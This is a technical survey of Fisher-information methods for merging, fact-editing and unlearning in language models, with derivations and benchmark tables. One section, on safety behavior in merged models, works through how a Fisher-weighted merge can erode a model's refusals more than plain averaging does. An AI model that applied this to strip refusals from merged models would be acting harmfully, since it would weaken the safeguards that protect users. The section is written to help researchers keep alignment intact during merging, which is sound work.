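### Deriving the weighted average

Many settings of the weights are compatible with the data that model i learned from, some more plausible than others. The distribution over them is the posterior, and training finds only its peak, θᵢ. Matena and Raffel fit a Gaussian around that peak, a step known as the Laplace approximation. Up to a constant, this gives

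log pᵢ(θ) ≈ −½ (θ − θᵢ)ᵀFᵢ(θ − θᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix of model i on its own training data. The merged weights maximize the sum of these logarithms over all the models. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so ΣFᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0 and

θ = (ΣFᵢ)⁻¹ ΣFᵢθᵢ

If every Fᵢ is the identity, the formula gives the plain average of the weights. The formula also makes sense without posteriors. Each quadratic term approximates the KL divergence between model i and the merged model on model i's data, so the Fisher merge minimizes the total divergence to second order.

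In practice Matena and Raffel keep only the diagonal of each matrix. For a single weight, with Fisher value fᵢ in model i, the merged value is

θ = Σλᵢfᵢθᵢ / Σλᵢfᵢ

The factor λᵢ sets the importance of model i as a whole. Suppose a weight has value 1 and Fisher information 4 in model 1, and value 3 and Fisher information 1 in model 2. If λ is the same for both models, the merged weight is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4.

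| | Fisher merge | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Merged value | 1.4 | 2 |
| Quadratic cost to model 1 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Quadratic cost to model 2 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The total falls by more than a third, but the cost to model 2 more than doubles. Minimizing a total protects no particular model.

Matena and Raffel merged five fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on each of three tasks. On all three, the Fisher merge beat the plain average of the models' weights and roughly matched the average of their predictions. In another experiment, they adapted models to biomedical and computer science text. The Fisher merge scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than the plain average on two tasks and 0.4 points lower on a third, all within the spread between training runs. Fisher merging took about a sixth of the computation of fine-tuning, nearly all of it to estimate the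 Fisher values.

### Other matrices in the place of F

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, use no gradients at all. Their method, RegMean, handles each linear layer separately. It looks for the matrix W whose outputs come closest to those of each source model's layer on that model's own inputs. Minimizing the summed squared error Σ E‖Wa − Wᵢa‖² gives

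W = (ΣWᵢAᵢ)(ΣAᵢ)⁻¹

where Aᵢ is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs a in model i. This is the input factor of K-FAC. RegMean is therefore Fisher merging with Aᵢ ⊗ I as the layer's Fisher matrix, or K-FAC with the output factor S replaced by the identity. It keeps the interactions between inputs that a diagonal Fisher discards. But it counts an error in any output coordinate as equally serious, even where later layers make no use of that coordinate. "Dataless" means that the person merging needs no training data, though somebody still has to run each model on data to compute Aᵢ.

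Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, begin with the model that merging tries to imitate, one trained on all the data together. Suppose that every model starts from base weights θ₀, and that fine-tuning minimizes the task loss ℓᵢ plus a penalty ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF₀(θ − θ₀) for leaving the base. At each model's minimum the two gradients cancel, so F₀(θᵢ − θ₀) = −∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ). For the jointly trained model θ*, F₀(θ* − θ₀) = −Σ∇ℓᵢ(θ*). Adding up the individual equations and subtracting them from the joint one gives

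θ* − [θ₀ + Σ(θᵢ − θ₀)] = −F₀⁻¹ Σ[∇ℓᵢ(θ*) − ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ)]

The bracket on the left is task arithmetic, a popular method that adds each model's change in weights, its task vector, to the base. Its error is the mismatch between the gradients on the right. Daheim and colleagues approximate each mismatch by Fᵢ(θ* − θᵢ) and solve for the merged weights:

θ = θ₀ + (F₀ + ΣFᵢ)⁻¹ Σ(F₀ + Fᵢ)(θᵢ − θ₀)

Gradient matching reduces to task arithmetic when every Fᵢ is zero, and to Fisher merging when F₀ is zero. Fisher merging therefore doesn't account for the models' common origin. If the weight in the example had a base value of 0 and F₀ = 1, gradient matching would give (5 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 6 = 1.83, which for quadratic losses is exactly the result of joint training. Task arithmetic would overshoot to 4, because it adds both changes in full. Fisher merging would give only 1.4, because it doesn't correct for the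 penalty that pulled both models toward the base.

Daheim and colleagues compared the methods on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by merging models for five sets of movie, restaurant and product reviews.

| Method | Matrix in the place of Fᵢ | Mean accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Identity | 94.1 |
| Task arithmetic, task vectors added in full | Zero, with F₀ = I | 91.8 |
| Task arithmetic, scaling tuned on test data | Zero, with F₀ = I | 94.4 |
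| Fisher merging | Diagonal Fisher | 94.3 |
| RegMean | Aᵢ ⊗ I | 94.5 |
| Gradient matching | Diagonal Fisher, plus F₀ | 94.5 |
| Joint training | None | 95.0 |

All the merges except unscaled task arithmetic scored within half a point of one another, so the choice of matrix hardly mattered on these easy, closely related tasks. Gradient matching has a practical advantage because it reached its score without tuning a scaling factor.

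### Searching for coefficients and learning the matrix

*Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DF-Merge, which combines task arithmetic's scaling of whole models with Fisher merging's weighting of individual parameters. DF-Merge multiplies each task vector by its own coefficient between 0 and 1, computes a diagonal Fisher at the rescaled weights from 30 unlabeled examples, and takes the Fisher-weighted average. It then measures the merged model's accuracy on labeled validation data. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and proposes the next coefficients. The search starts from 10 random settings and runs for 50 more rounds.

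Lee and colleagues merged models for six tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection, in two sizes of the language model T5.

| Mean accuracy (percent) | T5-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Fisher merging | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| Coefficient search without Fisher | 76.8 | 82.5 |
| DF-Merge | 78.1 | 83.6 |
| Joint training | 81.7 | 88.3 |

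Removing the Fisher weights from DF-Merge lowered the score by 1.3 points on T5-base and 1.1 on T5-large, and only the drop on T5-base was statistically significant. Removing the search for how much of each model to use lowered it by 5.5 and 13.7 points. Most of the gain over Fisher merging thus comes from this search, which requires labeled examples, though not many. On T5-base, searching with 5 percent of the validation data scored nearly as well as searching with all of it.

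Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *CAMEx*, merge parts of a single model. A mixture-of-experts layer holds several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each one suits the input. CAMEx blends the experts into one:

Ê = E + α Σ sᵢMᵢ(Eᵢ − E)

Here E is a shared expert, Eᵢ is another expert with router score sᵢ, and α scales the whole update. The matrix Mᵢ reshapes the difference between the two experts. A full Mᵢ would be too large to store, so CAMEx builds it from Kronecker products of small matrices. After training, CAMEx folds Mᵢ into the expert's weights, so it adds no overhead at inference.

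Nguyen and colleagues compare Mᵢ to the inverse Fisher matrix in a natural gradient step, with Eᵢ − E in place of the gradient. They report that merging with Mᵢ gives better results than merging without it in language modeling, text classification and question answering. But CAMEx learns Mᵢ by gradient descent on the task loss without estimating a Fisher matrix, and nothing relates the learned Mᵢ to KL divergence. The gradient that trains Mᵢ is the outer product of a loss gradient with a difference in weights, while the empirical Fisher uses the outer product of a loss gradient with itself. The improvement is therefore evidence that extra trainable parameters help the merge, and only indirect evidence for Fisher geometry.

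### How Fisher merging fails

The quadratic approximation is accurate only near a model's own weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the loss of a plain average of two trained models exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the models therefore quadruples the bound. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay close enough for averaging to work. Models trained separately may have their hidden units in different orders, in which case averaging mixes units that do unrelated things. Fisher weights don't fix this because they don't match units between models.

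Models that share a base may still merge poorly. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) aims to get accurate but shorter answers by merging an ordinary mathematics model with one that writes long chains of reasoning. The two models reason so differently that their weights lie far apart, which weakens the assumption that one can interpolate between them.

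Differences in scale between the Fisher matrices also cause errors. The posterior derivation implies summing squared gradients over the training examples, since more data make a posterior narrower. Averaging them instead gives every dataset equal influence, regardless of size. In the one-weight example, if model 2 had learned from ten times as many examples and its Fisher value rose from 1 to 10, the merged value would move from 1.4 to 2.43. In their sentiment test, Daheim and colleagues found that summing was slightly more accurate than averaging over all predictions (96.5 percent against 96.1), but accuracy on the small SST-2 dataset fell from 93.9 to 93.1. RegMean has the same problem, since the scale of its activation matrices varies substantially from model to model, according to *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024). The factors λᵢ can correct an overall imbalance,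 but choosing them requires a search on validation data. Matena and Raffel tried 50 values for each pair of models when they used merging to transfer skills between tasks.

Estimating Fisher values from a small sample lowered accuracy only slightly. Matena and Raffel merged a BERT model for RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, with a model trained on a much larger dataset of the same kind. Accuracy was 73.4 percent with Fisher values from the full training set and 72.7 percent with values from 256 examples, still above the plain average. How the merge handles tiny Fisher values can matter more. When all the models have a value near zero for some weight, the formula divides by a number close to zero. Daheim and colleagues got results several points better by adding about 10⁻¹⁰ to averaged Fisher values than by raising every small value to a floor such as 10⁻⁶. A floor makes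 all the values below it equal, so the merge takes a plain average of any weight whose values all fall below the floor.

Discarding the off-diagonal terms can also remove information that the merge needs. Suppose two weights have values (0, 0) in model 1 and (1, −1) in model 2. Both Fisher matrices have ones on the diagonal, but the off-diagonal entry is 0.9 in model 1 and −0.9 in model 2. Raising one weight while lowering the other therefore hardly affects model 1 but strongly affects model 2. The full formula gives merged weights of (0.95, −0.95), with a total penalty of 0.095. The diagonal formula uses the same matrix for both models, so it gives the plain average, (0.5, −0.5), with a penalty of 0.5.

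### Fisher merging against task arithmetic and newer methods

Fisher merging usually beats plain averaging, as it did in Li and colleagues' merging test, but its ranking against other methods evidently depends on the models and tasks. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) lists scores on seven language-understanding tasks, which average 56.1 for plain averaging, 58.7 for Fisher merging, 68.8 for RegMean and 69.7 for task arithmetic, compared with 82.0 for the separate fine-tuned models. In another of its comparisons, over eleven scores, Fisher merging averages 62.2, task arithmetic 59.2, and TIES-Merging, a variant of task arithmetic that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, 64.9.

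More elaborate merging rules don't reliably outperform simpler ones among data-free methods either. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), TIES-Merging stayed close to the base model's performance, while task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged. With four or more models, task arithmetic outperformed the best single fine-tuned model in three of four model families.

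Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, address the interactions between weights without using any data. For each weight matrix, they find one set of directions for all the task vectors, then separate the directions that all tasks use to a similar degree from those that one or a few tasks dominate. An existing method merges the common part, and a single coefficient scales the rest. This improved 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. The gains were large on RoBERTa-Large, where task arithmetic rose from 58.3 to 70.0 percent of the fine-tuned models' performance, and small on Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose from 93.7 to 94.1 percent. All the baselines are data-free, so the results don't show how the method compares with Fisher merging. They suggest that on some recent language models, simple merges leave little performance for a better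 matrix to recover.

### Safety behavior in the merged model

No published experiment appears to have measured whether Fisher weighting preserves refusals better than plain averaging does. The nearest evidence is about removing bad behavior. Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted its task vector from the original model. Plain subtraction cut the share of toxic continuations from 15.4 to 13.1 percent, and Fisher-weighted subtraction cut it to 12.8 percent. The weighting made a larger difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which rose from 24.9 to 30.3 with plain subtraction but only to 26.9 with Fisher weights. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Fisher weighting lowered toxicity by a further half a point but did not improve perplexity. Both methods needed a scaling factor because subtracting the full vector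 produced degenerate text.

Work on preserving safety behavior during merging has used weights other than Fisher weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) interpolated between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell toward the base model's level, while scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model. In Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it reduced harmfulness below that of the original instruction-tuned model, with 78.5 percent accuracy on the problems.

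According to *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the loss of alignment from a weight change δ is ½δᵀFδ to second order, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on alignment data. One could therefore include the aligned model in the merge and compute its Fisher matrix on safety prompts. But a Fisher merge can be less safe than a plain average because confident refusals have small Fisher values, which also weaken elastic weight consolidation. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing is a single parameter, and that one model refuses 99 percent of the time and another 50 percent. The second model's Fisher value is about 25 times as large, so the Fisher merge stays close to that model and refuses 54 percent of the time, while the plain average refuses 91 percent of the time. The quadratic formula also underestimates the Fisher merge's damage to the safer model, giving 0.10 nats when the exact KL divergence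 is 0.56.

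## Editing facts while protecting other behavior

Correcting a single fact, such as who runs a company, requires a far smaller change than merging, which changes every weight in a model. The edit must also avoid damaging the model's other knowledge and skills, which is difficult. Most methods change only W, the last matrix of a transformer layer's feed-forward block, in a few layers. W turns a long vector of the block's internal activations into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Editing researchers treat W as a lookup table. Its input at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Eiffel Tower", is the key k, and its output Wk carries information about the subject to later layers.

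The editor first uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. Let r be this vector minus Wk. The editor then adds to W a matrix Δ that satisfies Δk = r. W has thousands of input dimensions and this condition constrains Δ only along k, so many matrices satisfy it, with different effects on other prompts.

Researchers usually test whether the edited model gives the new answer (edit success), whether it still gives it when the question is reworded (generalization), and whether its answers about neighboring facts stay the same (specificity). Some also test general skills such as arithmetic and coding.

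### The cheapest edit and the cancellation of the output factor

The K-FAC approximation gives each edit a price. Adding Δ to W causes an average KL divergence of about ½tr(SΔAΔᵀ) on a sample of text, where A is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs and S that of its output gradients. The cheapest way to store the fact therefore solves

minimize tr(SΔAΔᵀ) subject to Δk = r

At the minimum there is a vector μ, with one entry per output coordinate, for which

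2SΔA = μkᵀ

Solving for Δ gives ½S⁻¹μkᵀA⁻¹. Multiplying by k and using the constraint shows that ½S⁻¹μ must equal r/(kᵀA⁻¹k), so

Δ = r kᵀA⁻¹ / (kᵀA⁻¹k)

S cancels, leaving the update used in ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME estimates A from Wikipedia text and never computes S, yet it produces the same edit as the full K-FAC matrix would. *Moir* proves that S cancels, even for several edits at once and when S has no inverse.

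Suppose W has two uncorrelated inputs and one output, and the inputs have mean squares of 4 and 0.25 on the sample text. For k = (1, 1) and r = 1, the shortest edit is (0.5, 0.5), and the mean squared change in the output on the sample text is 1.06. ROME's edit is (0.06, 0.94). It is a third longer, but the mean squared change is 0.24 because most of the edit acts on the input that is usually small.

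S cancels because the constraint fixes the change in every output coordinate for the key k. The only remaining choice is how Δ responds to other inputs, and the best response is the same for every coordinate. S still affects the price of the edit, which is proportional to

rᵀSr / (kᵀA⁻¹k)

Several vectors r might produce the new answer, and some would disturb other behavior much less than others. The output factor S is therefore irrelevant only once r is fixed. A method that chooses r and Δ together can benefit from using S.

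### Many edits at once

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published after ROME, stores many facts together. It collects the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the required changes as the columns of R. Without a further term for facts edited earlier, its update is

Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λA)⁻¹

A larger λ protects the sample text more strongly but stores the new facts less exactly. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the exact edit that disturbs the sample text least, and *Moir* uses this limit to extend the cancellation to MEMIT.

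People usually run MEMIT some way from this limit. The experiments in *Moir* set λ to 15,000. For a typical input, kᵀA⁻¹k is about equal to the number of inputs to W, which is between 11,008 and 14,336 in the models tested, so a single edit with such a key would achieve less than half of the intended change r. At that value of λ, S cancels only approximately, so including it in the penalty would change the resulting edit. MEMIT omits S because its objective weights all output coordinates equally.

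AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It computes the eigenvectors of A, keeps those with eigenvalues at or below a threshold, and restricts Δ to act only on the input's components along them. Such an edit barely changes the layer's output on the sample text, so the estimated KL divergence is close to zero whatever S is. AlphaEdit also penalizes the squared Euclidean length of the update.

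### Which text to protect

All three methods measure existing behavior only through A, so they protect only the behavior that the sample text exercises. That text is usually Wikipedia, which contains little arithmetic or code. *Moir* reports that after 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, a model with public training data, accuracy was 35.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 14.0 percent on the coding test HumanEval. Computing A from a mixture that matches the model's pretraining data raised these scores to 48.5 and 23.8 percent, but fewer edits carried over to reworded questions.

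Developers seldom publish their training data, and later training on instructions and preferences changes the model's activations. *Moir* therefore samples text from the model itself. It picks a random token from the vocabulary, has the model generate up to 256 more tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times. Without the random token, instruction-tuned models tend to start with phrases such as "Certainly!", and the sample covers less of what they can do.

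After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 percent on GSM8K with the self-generated sample and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia. After 5,000 edits applied one at a time, the scores were 56.6 and 0.2 percent. These results are good evidence that the choice of inputs determines what a Fisher-based edit protects, because the tests measure skills directly instead of the KL divergence that A helps to estimate.

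### CrispEdit: a cutoff on the curvature of the output

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) reintroduce S by choosing r and Δ together. They fine-tune the model on the new facts by gradient descent and allow only changes to which the output is insensitive.

Let aⱼ be the eigenvalues of A and sᵢ those of S. A weight change that responds to input direction j and writes to output direction i has curvature sᵢaⱼ. AlphaEdit blocks the change if aⱼ is large, whereas CrispEdit blocks it only if sᵢaⱼ is large. CrispEdit therefore allows an edit to respond to a common input as long as it writes in a direction that has little effect on later layers.

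The algorithm first runs the model on sample text and computes A, S and their eigenvectors for each layer it will edit. It marks the steepest pairs of directions, which together account for a chosen share γ of the total curvature. During fine-tuning, it projects every gradient Q with

Q_projected = U_out ((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M) U_inᵀ

The columns of U_in and U_out are the eigenvectors of A and S, respectively. M contains a 0 for each forbidden pair and a 1 for each allowed pair, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The formula rotates the gradient into the eigenvector basis, sets the forbidden entries to zero and rotates the result back. This avoids building the projector, which would have as many rows as the layer has weights.

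Ikram and colleagues measure damage by a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss after the edit and its linear approximation in the model's outputs. Subtracting this approximation removes the linear term of the loss, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. When the outputs are logits and the loss is cross-entropy, the gap is exactly the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, by the earlier identity for softmax distributions. CrispEdit therefore limits the Fisher norm of the edit, up to the K-FAC approximation.

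The CrispEdit paper also proves that every edit within AlphaEdit's exact null space lies within CrispEdit's. If an edit leaves the layer's output unchanged on every sample input, it can't change the model's predictions on those inputs, so its curvature is zero. The paper describes AlphaEdit's space as a strict subset, but the proof allows the two spaces to be equal, which happens if later layers respond to every possible change in the layer's output. In practice, both methods use approximate null spaces with separate cutoffs, and the theorem doesn't establish which approximate space is larger.

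Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model wrote its own answers, and another language model graded them. The table shows results for ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. For the "template" columns, they added a line to the prompt asking the model to answer the question.

| Percent correct after 3,000 ZsRE edits | New answer, template | Reworded, template | New answer, no template | Following instructions (IFEval) | Math (GSM8K) |
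|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 59.7 | 25.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Projection using A only (Adam-NSCL) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

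Each skill score comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points are within sampling error. CrispEdit took about 4 minutes and AlphaEdit more than 7 hours. With 10,000 edits, CrispEdit still gave 77.4 percent of the new answers with the template and scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K, while AlphaEdit fell to nearly zero on both.

Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer preserved the model's skills as well as CrispEdit did, without any curvature estimate. CrispEdit was better at storing the edits, and its advantage widened at 10,000 edits, where the one-layer method gave 53.5 percent of the new answers. The comparison with Adam-NSCL is closer to a test of S, because Adam-NSCL also projects gradients but uses only the layer's inputs. A small image-classification experiment makes the same comparison under more controlled conditions. A network learned to recognize handwritten digits and then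 clothing, with each projection tested over a range of cutoffs. At the same accuracy on clothing, K-FAC preserved digit recognition nearly as well as the exact curvature matrix did, while projection using only the inputs did clearly worse.

AlphaEdit outperformed CrispEdit on some measures. Without the template, it produced the new answers more often on the other two datasets, with 50.5 percent against CrispEdit's 38.4 on CounterFact and 73.9 against 28.4 on WikiBigEdit. It also protected neighboring facts better on CounterFact, where specificity was 69.1 percent, compared with 55.2 for CrispEdit and 89.4 for the unedited model. A Fisher matrix averaged over general text contains little information about the few prompts closest to an edit. In a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit reduced the instruction-following score from 48.3 to 32.8 percent but hardly changed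 the math score.

CrispEdit preserved LLaMA's math skills using Wikipedia text, even with only 100 samples. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Moir* that Wikipedia leaves math unprotected. The experiments used different models, layers and ways of storing facts, so we can't tell from them whether adding S makes the choice of text less important.

The scoring method also affects the results. Ordinary fine-tuning on ZsRE scored 99.1 percent when the test supplied the correct preceding tokens of each answer, but 46.8 percent when the model had to generate the answer itself. When asked about the status of a rare bird, the fine-tuned model repeated "endangered species" until it reached the output length limit.

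### FisherEdit: a penalty on each weight

A cutoff treats a direction just above the threshold as untouchable and one just below it as free. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, use a gradual penalty instead. For new keys K with required changes R, and keys K_p from earlier edits, they minimize

‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

The three terms store the new facts, protect facts edited earlier, and penalize changes to sensitive weights. Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal Fisher value of one weight, estimated from 1,000 exam questions in the MMLU benchmark. The penalty has the same form as in elastic weight consolidation, but here the minimum has an exact formula. Row i of the update is

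δᵢ = rᵢKᵀ(KKᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

where rᵢ is row i of R and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds row i of F. Every row has its own Dᵢ, so different output coordinates can respond to different inputs, which ROME's formula doesn't allow. The diagonal, on the other hand, discards the interactions between weights that A and S partly retain. Yang and colleagues also use the empirical Fisher, computed from the correct exam answers, instead of the true one.

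The experiments covered 975 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100, on three models. To count as a success, an edit only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the CrispEdit table, which are based on generated answers.

| Model and method | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 87.7 |
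| Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FisherEdit | 99.9 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FisherEdit | 99.4 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 84.1 |

Tuning AlphaEdit's length penalty as well shrinks the margins to 0.3 points on Llama, 1.9 on Qwen and 1.0 on Olmo. Over three runs on Llama with the edits in different orders, FisherEdit led by 2.5 points in generalization but only 0.2 in specificity. One would expect the larger lead to be in specificity, since the Fisher penalty is meant to protect other behavior. Specificity improved most clearly on another dataset, RippleEdits, where it rose from 33.4 to 42.3 percent on Olmo.

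The Fisher values improve specificity. Setting them all to 1 lowered specificity on Llama from 75.7 to 72.2 percent, and replacing just the largest 1 percent of them with the median lowered it to 74.0 percent. The method also largely preserved general skills. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, and AlphaEdit caused larger losses in coding and on graduate-level science questions.

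### Is hard projection the problem?

Yang and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's projection has little effect. Their best evidence is that switching it off hardly changed the scores over most settings of the length penalty, whereas changing the penalty had a large effect. They also point out that, at the default threshold, the projection removes only a few dozen of the thousands of input directions, so the projector is almost the identity matrix. That count alone doesn't show that the projection has little effect, because the removed directions have the largest eigenvalues and could account for most of an edit's KL divergence. Tightening the threshold raised specificity but reduced edit success, which suggests that the removed directions were also needed for storing new facts.

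One comparison in the results, however, suggests that AlphaEdit's projection helps when the length penalty is weak, though it relies on single runs. FisherEdit with every Fisher value set to 1 has the same objective as AlphaEdit without the projection. At the same penalty strength of 0.001, this version of FisherEdit had a specificity of 72.2 percent, and AlphaEdit had 75.0 percent.

They extend the criticism to CrispEdit without testing it. Ikram and colleagues' own tests of different cutoffs provide some of the missing evidence. The table gives LLaMA-3-8B's percentage of new answers (with the template) and its GSM8K score.

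| Share of curvature removed (γ) | ZsRE edits | ZsRE math | CounterFact edits | CounterFact math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 70% | 80.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 90% | 71.2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 99% | 37.8 | 73.0 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

A very strict cutoff blocks edits, as the criticism predicts. But at moderate settings, a stricter cutoff can improve both scores. On CounterFact, moving the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent raised edit success by 34 points and math by 33. Damaged models answer all questions poorly, including those about the edited facts, so protecting the model can help the edits. The criticism holds for AlphaEdit's default settings and for extreme cutoffs, but not for hard projection in general.

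FisherEdit differs from CrispEdit in its Fisher approximation, sample data, edited layers and solver, as well as in the softness of its constraint, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of a softer constraint. A fair test would keep CrispEdit's A and S and change only the cutoff. Dividing each entry of the rotated gradient by sᵢaⱼ + α would turn the projection into a damped natural gradient, which restrains steep directions gradually.

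### Editing activations instead of weights

Picozzi's method stores a fact without changing any weights. It computes a vector for each fact to add to the activations, and uses a shared rule to choose which prompts receive it. The vector is the step derived earlier for a fixed improvement at the smallest KL divergence, with a damped G in place of F. Here, the improvement is a set increase in the new answer's log-odds. The formula has the same form as ROME's update. Both find the smallest change that satisfies a linear condition, but G includes the sensitivity of the output, which ROME's A leaves out.

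In a test on 30 CounterFact records with GPT-2, every edit raised the new answer's log-odds by the target of 5, which multiplies its odds by about 148. With this increase held equal, edits that minimized Euclidean length caused 10.57 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens (95 percent interval 8.52 to 13.37). Picozzi also ran supporting tests on the larger GPT-2-XL, scoring 100 edits by the standard editing metrics and 300 by a stricter requirement on the new answer's probability margin.

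The GPT-2 result confirms that using the Fisher norm instead of Euclidean length gives a much less disruptive vector, at least as measured by the quantity the Fisher norm approximates. The comparison doesn't include ROME, MEMIT or CrispEdit, all of which already use part of the Fisher matrix. How well such edits protect unrelated prompts also depends on the selection rule, because a prompt that the rule correctly skips is unaffected whatever the norm of the vector.

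### What a curvature estimate misses after thousands of edits

A Fisher matrix describes a model at one set of weights. Each edit changes those weights, which also changes the activations that reach later layers and the sensitivity of the output. Yang and colleagues recomputed their Fisher values after 1,000 edits. In the edited layers, the rank correlation with the original values was between 0.86 and 0.90, and 72 to 75 percent of the weights originally in the most sensitive tenth were still there. The estimate had therefore changed slowly. When they updated it after every batch of edits, the scores fell slightly, but they computed the updates from the newly edited facts instead of the original exam questions, so this doesn't show whether recomputing the estimate on the original questions would help.

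Small changes to the output can also add up faster than the number of edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits changes the output by an estimated 0.0001 nats. If their effects are unrelated, the total is 0.1 nats. If they all push the output in the same direction, the quadratic estimate grows with the square of their number and reaches 100 nats, far outside the range where it is valid. FisherEdit doesn't account for this because it penalizes only each batch's change from the current weights. Penalizing the total change since the start, as elastic weight consolidation does, would account for it.

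Hard projection has an advantage here, because the sum of several edits within the allowed subspace also lies within it. The quadratic estimate of the loss increase from the combined edits is then at most half the cutoff curvature times their sum's squared length. This assumes that the update stays in the subspace, but Ikram and colleagues use Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and can push the step out of the subspace if applied after the projection. Their version for sequential editing also adds the A and S of each new batch to a running average, so that later edits avoid disturbing earlier ones. After 3,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100, the edited model gave 71.1 percent of the new answers with the template and still scored 74.0 on GSM8K.

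Even a direction with no curvature is safe only for small steps. When Yang and colleagues reduced AlphaEdit's length penalty to 0.00001, its updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence of edits, and the scores collapsed despite the projection. Limiting the Euclidean length of updates is therefore still useful, for the same reason that damping is.

Experimenters choose the strength of all the weight-editing methods by trial, not by setting a KL budget. They tune a penalty λ in MEMIT and FisherEdit, a threshold and a penalty in AlphaEdit, and a share of curvature in CrispEdit. The experiments also did not test whether edited models still refuse harmful requests. To help with both problems, editors could measure the KL divergence on ordinary and safety prompts, as suggested earlier for fine-tuning, after every batch of edits and undo any batch that exceeds a limit.

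## Removing memorized text and unwanted knowledge

Unlearning removes something a model already knows, whereas editing writes in a new answer. The developer starts with a forget set and a retain set. The forget set might contain private records, copyrighted passages or papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. The method must find weights, or directions in weight space, that matter a lot for the forget set and little for the retain set, and then change or remove them. Fisher matrices computed on the two sets measure how much each direction matters for each set.

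The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch gives this model, but retraining a large language model for every removal request costs too much.

### Noise scaled by the Fisher matrix

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, defined forgetting by the weights and not just the outputs. An attacker who inspects the weights should be unable to tell whether training included the forget set. Suppose that leaving it out would have shifted a given weight by roughly σ in an unknown direction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s masks the shift, and the information that remains is about σ²/(2s²) nats. The noise also raises the loss on the retained data by about ½Fs², where F is the weight's Fisher value on those data. Multiplying the first term by λ and minimizing the sum gives

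s = (λσ²/F)^(1/4)

A weight with a Fisher value 10,000 times smaller therefore gets ten times as much noise. The formula doesn't use the forget set, so it adds the most noise to the weights that least affect the model's predictions on the retained data, whether or not those weights store anything unwanted.

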